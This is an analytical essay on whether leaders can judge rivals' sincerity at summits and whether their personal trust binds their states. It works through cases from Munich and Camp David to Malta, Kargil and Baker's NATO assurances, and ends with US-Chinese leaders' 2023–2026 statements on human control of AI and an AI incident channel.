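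Holmes told William & Mary that he had been optimistic about the Singapore summit because Americans could not learn from their offices whether North Korea wanted nuclear weapons for defence or attack. He thought defence was more likely and that, if so, only a relationship of trust could reassure Kim. But the answer may matter less than he hoped, because even a ruler who wants the weapons only for defence has reason to keep them when a later president could break Trump's promises. Trump and Kim probably understood each other's terms better in Hanoi than in Singapore, and that was enough to end the negotiation. The Singapore statement had been easier to sign because it was vaguer and each leader could read his own meaning into it.

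### Camp David in 1978 and 2000

Holmes and Yarhi-Milo think empathy helps to explain why some summits succeed and others fail. According to Diplolearn, they define it as the ability to understand what other people think and feel without necessarily sympathising with them. Their paper *The psychological logic of peace summits* (2017) compares two summits at Camp David. Jimmy Carter's talks there in 1978 led to peace between Egypt and Israel, while Bill Clinton's in 2000, between the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, failed. Holmes and Yarhi-Milo distinguish empathy that a leader conveys to his adversary from relational empathy, which exists between the two and which a skilled mediator can help to build. They argue that a leader who conveys empathy is showing good faith rather than weakness.

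A hostile leader might be very good at empathy, because understanding what a rival fears also helps him exploit it. Holmes's book discusses a correlation between emotional intelligence and deception. Empathy may therefore help two sincere leaders agree on terms without helping either know that the other is sincere.

*Explaining the Camp David Summit* traces the outcome of the summit of 5 to 17 September 1978 to the psychology and relationships of the people there. Begin and Sadat quarrelled so badly in the first few days that Carter kept them apart for most of the remaining time, while he and his staff carried drafts between the two leaders' cabins. When Sadat packed his bags to leave, Carter appealed to their friendship and persuaded him to stay. On the last day, when Begin was refusing to sign, Carter brought him photographs inscribed to each of his grandchildren, and Begin softened.

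Begin and Sadat made more progress once they stopped meeting, which does not fit well with the view that being together builds trust between rivals. Meeting in person mattered mainly between each of them and Carter. Sadat could rely on his friend Carter without relying on Begin, and Carter could support the agreement with American aid, which neither Begin nor Sadat could offer the other. Holmes blames the two leaders' poor meetings on their arguments about history. They might have done better together with a different agenda, but they did not need to get along better to reach an agreement.

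Separation does not explain the difference between the two Camp David summits either. Barak and Arafat spent two weeks there in July 2000 and held almost no serious negotiations alone together, largely because Barak avoided them. Holmes and Yarhi-Milo emphasise the mediator, and Arafat did complain that Clinton's team was too close to the Israelis. But Barak and Arafat also had a much harder task than the leaders in 1978, when Israel could return the Sinai Peninsula in exchange for peace with its strongest neighbour. They had to settle the future of Jerusalem and of the Palestinian refugees while Barak's governing coalition was collapsing and Arafat protested that he was not ready for a summit.

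Personal explanations of the 1978 success also compete with each other. Eagle notes in *"Optimal" Behavior in International Negotiation* that many people credit Begin's bargaining tactics. Holmes considers costly signals and "ripeness" as alternatives to his own account. Ripeness is the idea that rivals make peace when continuing the conflict hurts both and they can see a way out.

The 1978 Camp David Accords allow a closer comparison because they had two parts, both negotiated by the same three leaders. One part led to a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel in March 1979, but talks on the other, Palestinian self-government, failed. The leaders had the same capacity for empathy in both negotiations, so the difficulty of the subject and the absence of the Palestinians must account for much of the difference.

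Even the successful Camp David summit left Carter and Begin in disagreement about what Begin had promised. Carter believed that Begin had agreed to build no new settlements in the occupied territories while the talks on self-government continued. Begin insisted that he had promised a freeze of only three months. Begin may have misled Carter, or Carter may have heard what he hoped to hear, but 12 days of meeting in person did not prevent the dispute.

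### Six summits compared

| Summit | Impression or reading | What followed | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich talks, 1938 | Chamberlain thinks Hitler will keep his word | Hitler occupies Prague within six months | False judgement of sincerity |
| Vienna, 1961 | Kennedy thinks Khrushchev is serious about Berlin | No treaty, but the Wall goes up | Real disagreement; perhaps Khrushchev misjudged Kennedy's resolve |
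| Slovenia, 2001 | Bush thinks Putin trustworthy | A year of cooperation, then growing hostility | Possibly a sincere rival who changed |
| Singapore and Hanoi, 2018–19 | Trump thinks Kim is serious about disarming | Kim pauses long-range tests and keeps his weapons | Misunderstanding, then incompatible terms |
| Camp David, 1978 | Begin and Sadat clash; each works through Carter | Egypt and Israel make peace | None on Sinai; a misunderstanding on settlements |
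| Camp David, 2000 | Barak and Arafat barely negotiate in person | No agreement | Incompatible terms, with little empathy |

Munich is the only clear case among these summits of a leader trusting a liar. The other summits damage Holmes's theory less than sceptics suggest, but none provides good evidence that a leader correctly read a hidden intention from his rival's face.

### Why famous summits are a misleading sample

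Leaders tend to meet when agreement is already likely, which makes meetings look more useful than they are. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs of rivals are ready for a deal and 60 are not. Three-quarters of the ready pairs hold a summit, and one-fifth of the others do. Ready pairs have a 60 per cent chance of reaching agreement and the others a 10 per cent chance, whether they meet or not. Of the 42 pairs that meet, about 46 per cent agree, compared with 19 per cent of the 58 that don't. The summits appear to more than double the rate of agreement despite having no effect.

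De Posch reports that Holmes chose negotiations that were unlikely to succeed at the start. This helps with the problem if he judged their chances by what people knew beforehand, but all his cases still ended in some sort of agreement.

People also remember summits for how they ended, which can bias the record in the other direction. Suppose 100 leaders come home trusting a rival, and 80 of the rivals keep their promises. If historians write about half of the betrayals and a tenth of the promises kept, their books will contain ten betrayals and eight successes. A reader would think that leaders who trust a rival are usually wrong, even though these leaders were right four times out of five. Historians do write about spectacular successes, such as Reagan's with Gorbachev, but seldom about routine promises that were kept.

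Mistaken distrust is even harder to find, because a leader who wrongly takes a sincere rival for a liar makes no agreement that historians could later examine. This puts defenders of personal diplomacy at a disadvantage, since they can't cite treaties that suspicion prevented, while critics can cite Munich. Lists of famous errors therefore overrepresent misplaced trust relative to excessive suspicion.

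### A study that could settle the question

A fair test has to compare leaders' estimates before and after each meeting with those of advisers who read only the transcript. Both groups would give the probability of specific events, such as the other side signing a treaty by December or testing a long-range missile within a year, rather than vague statements about trust. Researchers would also need a register of every planned summit between rivals, including cancelled ones.

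Researchers could score each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a leader is 50 per cent sure before a summit that his rival will keep a promise, and 80 per cent sure afterwards. The leader's score improves from 0.25 to 0.04 if the rival keeps the promise, but worsens to 0.64 if the rival breaks it. His new confidence would improve his average score only if rivals who impressed him this much kept more than 65 per cent of their promises.

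Such a study would take a long time. If leaders are no better than the people in lie-detection experiments, who were right 54 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 1,200 summits to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing their skill from guessing by the usual statistical standard. If leaders are right 65 per cent of the time, about 85 summits would be enough. Including foreign ministers would produce results sooner, but researchers would learn less about heads of government.

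The ideal test of whether meeting in person helps would be to choose at random which leaders met and which spoke by video. No government would agree to that, but the 2020 pandemic had a similar effect because it led to many meetings being cancelled for reasons unrelated to how well the leaders got on.

Old archives are a more practical place to start. *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Robert Trager's book, describes two related datasets he built from British diplomatic correspondence between 1855 and July 1914. Researchers could use such papers to compare what diplomats expected before and after each conversation with what happened. Sartori warns in the discussion that diplomats may have written to impress their superiors or to promote a policy they favoured. Hall adds that researchers can't tell from the papers which signals the diplomats overlooked,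 and that European diplomats of the period shared rules and expectations that later rivals may lack.

A leader's later conduct does not always show whether he lied at a summit or changed his mind afterward. To tell the difference, researchers need records of what he was planning at the time. The Allies captured records of Hitler's plans in 1945, but any records of Putin's plans from 2001 or Kim's from 2018 remain secret.

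## Whether trust between two leaders binds their states

Records of a leader's secret plans could show that he was sincere, but not that his state would have kept his promises. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev embraced in Vienna in June 1979 after signing SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Carter needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it and struggled to find the votes. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never came into force.

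### How a leader's promise becomes a state's conduct

Officials have to turn a summit promise into detailed terms and orders. The armed forces have to obey the orders, a legislature may have to approve or fund the terms, and the leader's successors have to leave them in place. Most of these people were not at the meeting. In a discussion of Wheeler's book with colleagues, Jervis notes that powerful figures who missed the meeting that created the trust may object to its results. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders and the rest of their government read a rival differently. In the same discussion, Stein adds that this difference matters most when soldiers or officials can veto an agreement or have wide discretion in carrying it out.

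Yarhi-Milo calls this the aggregation problem, because a theory of how two people come to trust each other does not explain how their governments do. Wheeler accepts that he has not solved it, but he separates a leader's intent and integrity from his capacity to deliver what he promises. A leader may trust a rival's intentions but doubt his capacity. Even if two leaders trust each other completely, one may fail to persuade his own army to trust the other side.

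Capacity is easy to add to the earlier model. Let s be the probability that the rival leader is sincere, and c the probability that his state will do what he has sincerely promised. Cooperating is worthwhile when

s × c ≥ 2/3.

A leader who is 90 per cent sure of his rival, but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance (c) that the rival's state will follow him, should expect cooperation 54 per cent of the time. Another meeting that made him certain of the rival would raise this to only 60 per cent. If he learned instead that the rival had won over his own generals, and c rose to 80 per cent, he should expect cooperation 72 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold.

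A leader's capacity to keep a promise falls quickly when several groups can block it. If the army, the legislature and the next leader each have an 85 per cent chance of accepting it, and they decide independently, the chance that all three accept it is only 61 per cent. In practice their decisions are linked, since a leader popular enough to win over the legislature can often control the army too.

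### Leaders who can decide alone

In some political systems, one leader's plans largely determine what the state does, so judging that leader correctly is very useful. No legislature or ministry could have held Hitler to the Munich agreement. Sadat flew to Jerusalem even though his foreign minister resigned over the trip, and Egypt made peace even though a later foreign minister resigned at Camp David.

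Democratic leaders sometimes act alone as well. According to Wheeler, after the Singapore summit Trump called the annual American exercises with South Korea "very provocative" and cancelled them without consulting South Korea, Japan or even the Pentagon. But American and South Korean forces kept holding smaller exercises, which North Korea took as evidence of bad faith. If Kim had concluded at Singapore that Trump meant what he said about the exercises, he might have been right about Trump but still too hopeful about what the United States would do.

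A leader who can make a concession without anyone's consent can withdraw it the same way. A concession takes longer to obtain when the leader must first overcome the army's objections and win a vote in the legislature, but it is then better evidence of what the state will do, because the people most likely to obstruct it have already had their chance.

### Bush's pause and the Malta summit

George H. W. Bush was vice-president during all of Reagan's summits with Gorbachev and had met Gorbachev several times. When he joined the two men on Governors Island in December 1988, he said he would need "a little time to review the issues", according to the National Security Archive. In February 1989 he ordered a strategic review of relations. The resulting pause lasted until the spring, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, and Gorbachev complained that the negotiations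 were losing momentum.

World History Commons' *National Security Directive 23* describes a disagreement among Bush's advisers about Gorbachev's sincerity. Some wanted to support his reforms, while others suspected him of scheming to divide the United States from its allies. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, wondered whether Gorbachev was "for real" or only wanted a more efficient Soviet system that could compete better. In a 1999 interview excerpted in the Miller Center's *What We Sought in Eastern Europe* (2025), he recalled sensing that Reagan's team thought the struggle was over. He doubted it, mainly because he had seen "zero movement about Eastern Europe". Reagan's good opinion of Gorbachev did not satisfy Scowcroft, who was looking for a costly signal.

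A successor has some reason to discount his predecessor's trust. Suppose Bush thought that Reagan would come to trust every sincere Soviet leader he got to know, but also three-quarters of the deceivers. Reagan's trust would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which would raise Bush's estimate that Gorbachev was sincere from 50 to 57 per cent. The INF Treaty, however, did not depend on Bush's opinion of Reagan's judgement, and both sides went on destroying missiles and receiving inspectors throughout the pause.

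Bush proposed a meeting in July 1989, after reform communists in Poland and Hungary had urged him to reach out to Gorbachev. *Bush and Gorbachev at Malta* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009) uses Bush's memoir to show that he mainly feared events in Eastern Europe would get out of hand. He planned to avoid arms control at Malta. Gorbachev told him there that the Soviet Union would never start a war and was ready to stop considering the United States an enemy. To the Americans' surprise, he also wanted American troops to stay in Europe.

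Gorbachev had already said this in public several times, and on 29 November, three days before the summit, the State Department's intelligence analysts had predicted that he would probably say it again. So Bush learned at Malta what his own government already knew. This fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give most attention to vivid encounters, but it only weakly supports the idea that a meeting gives a government evidence it cannot get elsewhere.

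On 5 December Condoleezza Rice, then on Bush's staff, wrote that he had committed himself to an ambitious arms control programme and that "the bureaucracy must not get in the way". But Defence Secretary Dick Cheney and the US Navy resisted on-site inspection and wanted to protect the cruise missiles on American submarines. The two sides did not sign START, the treaty on strategic weapons, until July 1991.

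Savranskaya and Blanton blame the pause for delaying disarmament by at least two years, by which time Gorbachev no longer had the power at home to deliver his side. An article review by H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, draws on the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson's work to argue that Malta was a turning point rather than a missed opportunity. Bush's team left convinced that Gorbachev did not want a crackdown, and understood better how Germany might unite without violence. These judgements are compatible, because Bush changed his mind over a weekend but his government then took 20 months to finish the treaty.

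Bush's team had focused on whether Gorbachev was sincere, but his hold on power turned out to be the greater weakness. Two weeks before the Malta summit, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that he was "relatively secure" as leader. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence, John Helgerson, dissented and expected him to lose control of events. Hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev less than three weeks after he signed START, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

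### Lahore and Kargil

Vajpayee crossed the border by bus on 20 February 1999 to meet Sharif in Lahore, nine months after their countries had both tested nuclear weapons. The two leaders signed a declaration, and their senior diplomats signed a memorandum promising talks on nuclear doctrine and advance notice of ballistic missile tests. Meanwhile, Pakistani soldiers were crossing the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupying heights near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. Indian forces discovered them in May. Hundreds died on each side before Sharif flew to Washington in July and agreed to withdraw.

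Sharif has said that the army kept the operation from him and that he learned of it when Vajpayee telephoned. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the army, wrote in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, that his officers had begun briefing Sharif in January, before Vajpayee's visit. The Pakistani journalist Nasim Zehra, in *From Kargil to the Coup* (2018), dates the first full briefing to 17 May, after the fighting had started. Neither man is a neutral witness, since Sharif did not want to appear to have deceived his guest and Musharraf did not want sole responsibility for a defeat. Both could also be telling part of the truth, if officers told Sharif about increased activity in Kashmir without explaining that regular soldiers were crossing the line.

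If Sharif knew and understood the plan, Vajpayee misjudged his sincerity at Lahore, much as Chamberlain misjudged Hitler's. If Sharif knew nothing, Vajpayee judged his sincerity correctly but overestimated Sharif's control of the army. If Sharif knew only part of the plan, the case is harder to classify, because he may have wanted peace and also hoped that a little pressure in Kashmir would improve the terms. Minutes of the early briefings and the maps that officers showed him would help establish what he knew.

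Wheeler treats the case as a failure of capacity, in which Musharraf vetoed the peace process. The timing complicates this interpretation. Soldiers were already moving when Vajpayee arrived, so Musharraf cannot have started the operation in response to the meeting, though he could have called it off afterwards and did not.

Whatever he thought of Sharif, Vajpayee also knew that generals had ruled Pakistan for nearly half its history. If this led him to give the army only an even chance of following Sharif, then even a perfect reading of Sharif's intentions could not have raised his estimate of the chance of cooperation above 50 per cent.

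Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999, so Vajpayee eventually had to negotiate with him. In November 2003 the Indian and Pakistani armies began a ceasefire along the Line of Control that largely held for several years. Vajpayee had much less reason to trust Musharraf than to trust Sharif, but Musharraf could get Pakistan's army to honor an agreement.

### Baker's assurances about NATO

In early 1990 East and West Germany were moving quickly towards unification. The Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, so the Americans wanted Gorbachev to accept a united Germany inside NATO. On 9 February James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, made the case to him in Moscow. In the American record published by the National Security Archive, Baker says that if American forces stayed in a Germany that was in NATO, NATO's jurisdiction would not extend "one inch to the east".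 He later asked whether Gorbachev would prefer an independent Germany outside NATO or one with ties to NATO and such assurances, and told him he need not answer.

Gorbachev's reply is clearest in the Soviet notes, published in the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990). He said that any broadening of the NATO zone was unacceptable, and Baker answered, "We agree with that." This exchange does not appear in the American record, where censors removed some text at that point. In both versions, Gorbachev then declined to reach a conclusion that day.

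Savranskaya and Blanton (2017) argue in *NATO Expansion* that Baker's words were part of "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security" that Western leaders gave in 1990 and 1991, and that these assurances covered more than the status of East German territory. They therefore think the Russians had reason to feel misled when NATO later admitted former Soviet allies. Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS, 2018) describes this argument as unexpected support for a Russian narrative and identifies Baker's talks as the main evidence for it.

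The main argument for a narrower reading is that Baker was talking about Germany. Poland and Hungary still belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and East Germany was the only territory that NATO was about to gain. Baker was also proposing terms in a negotiation, and Gorbachev had not accepted them. In 2014 Gorbachev said that nobody had raised NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe at the time, but also that the expansion violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

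Baker may have been sincere without describing his government's policy. He told Gorbachev that the Germans had not yet agreed to his approach. On the same day, Bush wrote to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, proposing a "special military status" for East German territory, which implied that NATO would protect it. Baker soon stopped using his formula about jurisdiction.

*Two plus Four*, an account by a member of the West German negotiating team, describes the hectic diplomacy between February and July 1990 that produced a written settlement. The treaty, signed in September, bars foreign troops and nuclear weapons from being stationed in the former East Germany. It does not mention NATO membership for countries further east. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, after Bush, Baker and Gorbachev had all left office.

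Because nobody wrote down a wider assurance, later leaders were left arguing about what Baker had meant, with no text to keep, amend or openly reject. Gorbachev's best opportunity to get a written assurance was to demand it in exchange for withdrawing his troops from Germany, and once they had gone Russia had much less to offer. In December 2021 Russia demanded written guarantees against further NATO expansion. A written promise might not have lasted either. Russia promised in writing in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and broke that promise in 2014, though the text leaves little doubt about what it had promised.

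Holmes judges the diplomacy of 1989 and 1990 more favourably. He considers the talks between Bush and Gorbachev, Baker and Shevardnadze, and Bush and Kohl important to German unification. He also discusses how little trust there was, which is consistent with his theory because the theory does not require a bond. The historian Diana Villiers Negroponte is similarly positive in the Wilson Center's *Master Negotiator*, praising Baker for supporting self-determination without making Gorbachev feel threatened.

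Germany's peaceful unification in October 1990, less than eight months after Baker's visit, was the main achievement and supports them. Money also helped, as Kohl offered about 15 billion marks in grants and credit towards the withdrawal of Soviet troops. NATO's expansion in 1999 does not prove that Gorbachev misread Baker. American leaders had not yet decided on it in February 1990, and Gorbachev could not have learned from Baker's face what a different president would want several years later.

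### Treaties, inspectors and standing commissions

In May 1990 Gorbachev told Baker that their regular meetings were a way to maintain and increase "the capital we have accumulated", according to the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Gorbachev and Baker* (1990). By the end of January 1993 Gorbachev, Baker and Bush were all out of office, but the START treaty that Bush and Gorbachev had signed survived. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed in 1992 to take over its obligations under the treaty, which came into force in 1994.

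A written agreement gives instructions to officials who never met the other leader. If it includes inspection, a successor can also keep it while trusting the rival less than his predecessor did. In the earlier example, inspection lowered the trust threshold from two-thirds to one-third. A new leader who put the chance of cooperation at 50 per cent would therefore keep an agreement with inspectors but abandon one without them.

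Disputes still arise, and a standing commission can deal with many of them before they reach the leaders. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegates discussed compliance with arms treaties in private. If an American satellite photographed something odd, American delegates could ask for an explanation without accusing Moscow publicly. The commission worked less well when the violation was real. The Americans complained for years about a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, but the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke a treaty only in 1989, under Gorbachev. Admitting it was a political decision that the delegates had no power to make.

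Working groups can continue when relations between leaders fail. At the 1972 Moscow summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, their governments agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies and on regular meetings of officers to review recent incidents. The officers kept meeting in the early 1980s, even though no American president met a Soviet leader between June 1979 and November 1985. Their subject was narrow and both navies wanted to avoid collisions, so their example is weak evidence that officers would keep meeting to discuss weapons that one side wanted to hide.

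### When friendship between leaders delays agreement

Officials can do little if their leader wants to settle the main question himself. Stein observes that Trump and Kim bypassed the usual preparation for summits and relied on their meetings to break the deadlock. Before the Hanoi summit, North Korean negotiators told the Americans that they had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons and that Kim would settle the matter with Trump.

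Kim had a reason to make his officials wait, and it grew stronger the warmer his friendship with the president seemed. Suppose American officials would accept terms worth 5 to Kim, and he thinks the president has a 70 per cent chance of accepting terms worth 8. If the president refuses, Kim gets nothing. Waiting for the president is worth 5.6 on average, so Kim does better by holding his officials back. If he thought the chance was only 60 per cent, waiting would be worth 4.8, and he would let his officials negotiate.

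Warm but vague talks need not have this effect. Two months after Malta, Gorbachev told Baker that he and Bush had spoken there "more on a philosophical plane", as the Wilson Center's *Soviet Record of Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev and US Secretary of State* (1990) shows. The larger delegations at that session then discussed arms control in detail. Bush and Gorbachev had left their ministers free to negotiate and set a full summit for 1990 as a deadline.

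### How to tell that institutions have replaced personal trust

If two states keep an agreement while their leaders are friends, the agreement may depend entirely on that friendship. There would be better evidence that it binds the states if they kept it after both leaders left office, especially if the new leaders had opposed it. Inspectors and commissions should also keep working when the leaders are not speaking, and officials should be able to settle a serious incident without one leader calling the other.

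Two states may comply with an agreement for years only because they still benefit from it or fear the penalty for breaking it. Trust requires accepting vulnerability, so researchers should check whether armies and ministries take steps that the other side could exploit, as well as whether they obey the rules. For example, a state might withdraw troops from a border, cancel a weapon intended for use against the former enemy, or allow an exception to the agreement that the other side could abuse. Confidential intelligence estimates could show whether it did so because officials expected the other side to behave well or simply because the state was short of money.

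Peace between Egypt and Israel comes close to meeting this standard, although Begin and Sadat never trusted each other much. Gunmen killed Sadat in October 1981, while Israel still occupied about a third of the Sinai. Israel returned that land the following April, and Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty. International observers and American aid gave both governments reasons to comply, so calculation alone could explain their early compliance. Stein writes that the agreement grew stronger over the decades, until the two countries' leaders were working together on shared security problems. In the 2010s Israel allowed Egypt to send more troops into the Sinai than the treaty permits, to fight militants there.

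## What US and Chinese leaders have agreed in person about AI

The six meetings between the US and Chinese presidents from November 2023 to November 2026 produced only a few sentences about AI, whereas Egypt and Israel had a detailed treaty to keep. After such meetings, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. Each has reason to describe the conversation in its own favour, so a promise is much better evidence of an agreement when both governments report it than when only one does.

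### Biden and Xi at Woodside and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Both governments listed talks between their officials about AI among the results. The two leaders also restored the military contacts that China had cut in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Neither offered to limit his country's work on AI. A month before the meeting, the US had tightened its controls on sales of AI chips to China.

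Officials held the promised talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said afterwards they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. Each government supported the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly that year, but the resolutions were not binding and more than 100 other countries also supported them.

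Biden and Xi made a more specific promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, agreeing that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes as a forerunner of the one in Shenzhen. The United States, Britain and France had already committed themselves to this in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same six months before the summit. The meeting therefore gave Xi an occasion to accept a position he had already had plenty of time to consider.

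The Lima promise required little of either country. Neither was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and neither can inspect the other's command systems. But the promise was clear enough that a later government would know if it was breaking it. Biden had two months left in office when he made it, and on 2 December his administration restricted China's access to the advanced memory chips that AI systems use.

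### Trump and Xi from Busan to Washington

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and the main result was a trade truce. According to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, the United States agreed to lower tariffs, while China agreed to buy more American farm goods and ease its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Xi named AI as one of several possible areas of cooperation, but the leaders set up nothing to pursue it. In December Trump said he would let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip but not Nvidia's best.

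At their next meeting, in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. It is less clear what they agreed about AI. The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian saying on 24 July that China was ready to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI. They must have reached this consensus in Beijing or earlier, but Chinese officials use the phrase for anything from a detailed plan to a friendly exchange.

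The Washington summit of September 2026 produced more, and officials had prepared most of it, as Lebovic and Saunders would expect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for economic talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed on a formal way to communicate, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. On 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it could confirm this, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Two days later, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

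According to the White House fact sheet on the summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, whose "next exchange" would take place by November. The word "next" suggests that the White House counted an earlier conversation, probably the one in New York, as the first. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

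The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and that all sides could keep discussing the matter. Chinese officials still use their usual term for AI. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how the White House could present a polite Chinese response as an agreement.

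Trump and Xi seemed to disagree widely on AI policy in Washington. Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep its development "always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

### Three accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen

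Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump, Bessent and the Chinese government have since described what the two leaders agreed about AI in different terms.

Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought some limits on AI, at least minimal ones, would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would make "some joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. He did not say what the guardrails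 would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

These remarks are good evidence that Trump and Xi discussed limiting AI and that Trump came away favouring some kind of limits, but they include nothing specific that either country must now do or stop doing. Trump also gave a speech in Shenzhen opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This need not contradict his other remarks, since a leader can reject worldwide rules and still want a private understanding with one rival. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the leaders' approaches as contrasting even on the day they met.

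Bessent gave a more definite account on CNBC on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports him saying that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

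These versions differ widely in what they would prohibit. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A strict rule about "any military decisions" might forbid this, but a rule about launching major operations would not. The narrower rule would also allow a general to approve an offensive and then let AI choose every target. Centrum.cz raises the same question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

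Human approval may not mean much in any case. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he says, commanders on either side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He calls for work on concrete scenarios in which AI errors could start or worsen a war. The American government has meanwhile been expanding its use of military AI. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

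In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions or report that Trump accepted Xi's proposal. The only reported agreement between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Xinhua's fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump suggested more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

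Xi's wording is broader and vaguer than Bessent's. Keeping AI under human control could mean restraining weapons or preventing a civilian system from escaping its developers. A Chinese official could sincerely say that Xi and Trump agreed on human control without accepting any rule about the army.

### What Beijing has confirmed and who has met

No Chinese official appears to have repeated Bessent's version by the end of November. VOA reported on 24 November that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Four days later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

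| Promise | American account | Chinese account | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI risks (Woodside) | Agreed | Agreed | One round, in May 2024 |
| Human control of nuclear use (Lima) | Agreed | Agreed | No means of checking |
| The name "super intelligence" (Washington) | Agreed | China "respects" the American wording | China still uses its own term |
| Channel for AI incidents (Washington) | Agreed | Agreed | No published rules for using it |
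| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned | No text |
| Joint guardrails (Shenzhen) | Agreed, according to Trump | Xi calls for human control | No text |

China's silence is some evidence against Bessent's version, because Beijing has confirmed such agreements before. It published the Lima promise straight away and confirmed the incident channel within a week of Bessent's talks in New York. Suppose an observer first thought it 70 per cent likely that Trump and Xi had agreed to the rule Bessent described. If they had, the chance that Beijing would confirm it within ten days might be 60 per cent. If Bessent had overstated a looser conversation, the chance might be only 10 per cent. Ten days of silence would then be 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, times as likely if the agreement is real as if it is not, and the observer's estimate should fall from 70 to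 about 51 per cent.

The observer should not put the probability of a real agreement much lower without further evidence. Beijing has not denied the agreement, and it could be keeping quiet about a real one because Chinese generals object to a public limit on their weapons or because Xi wants to see a text first.

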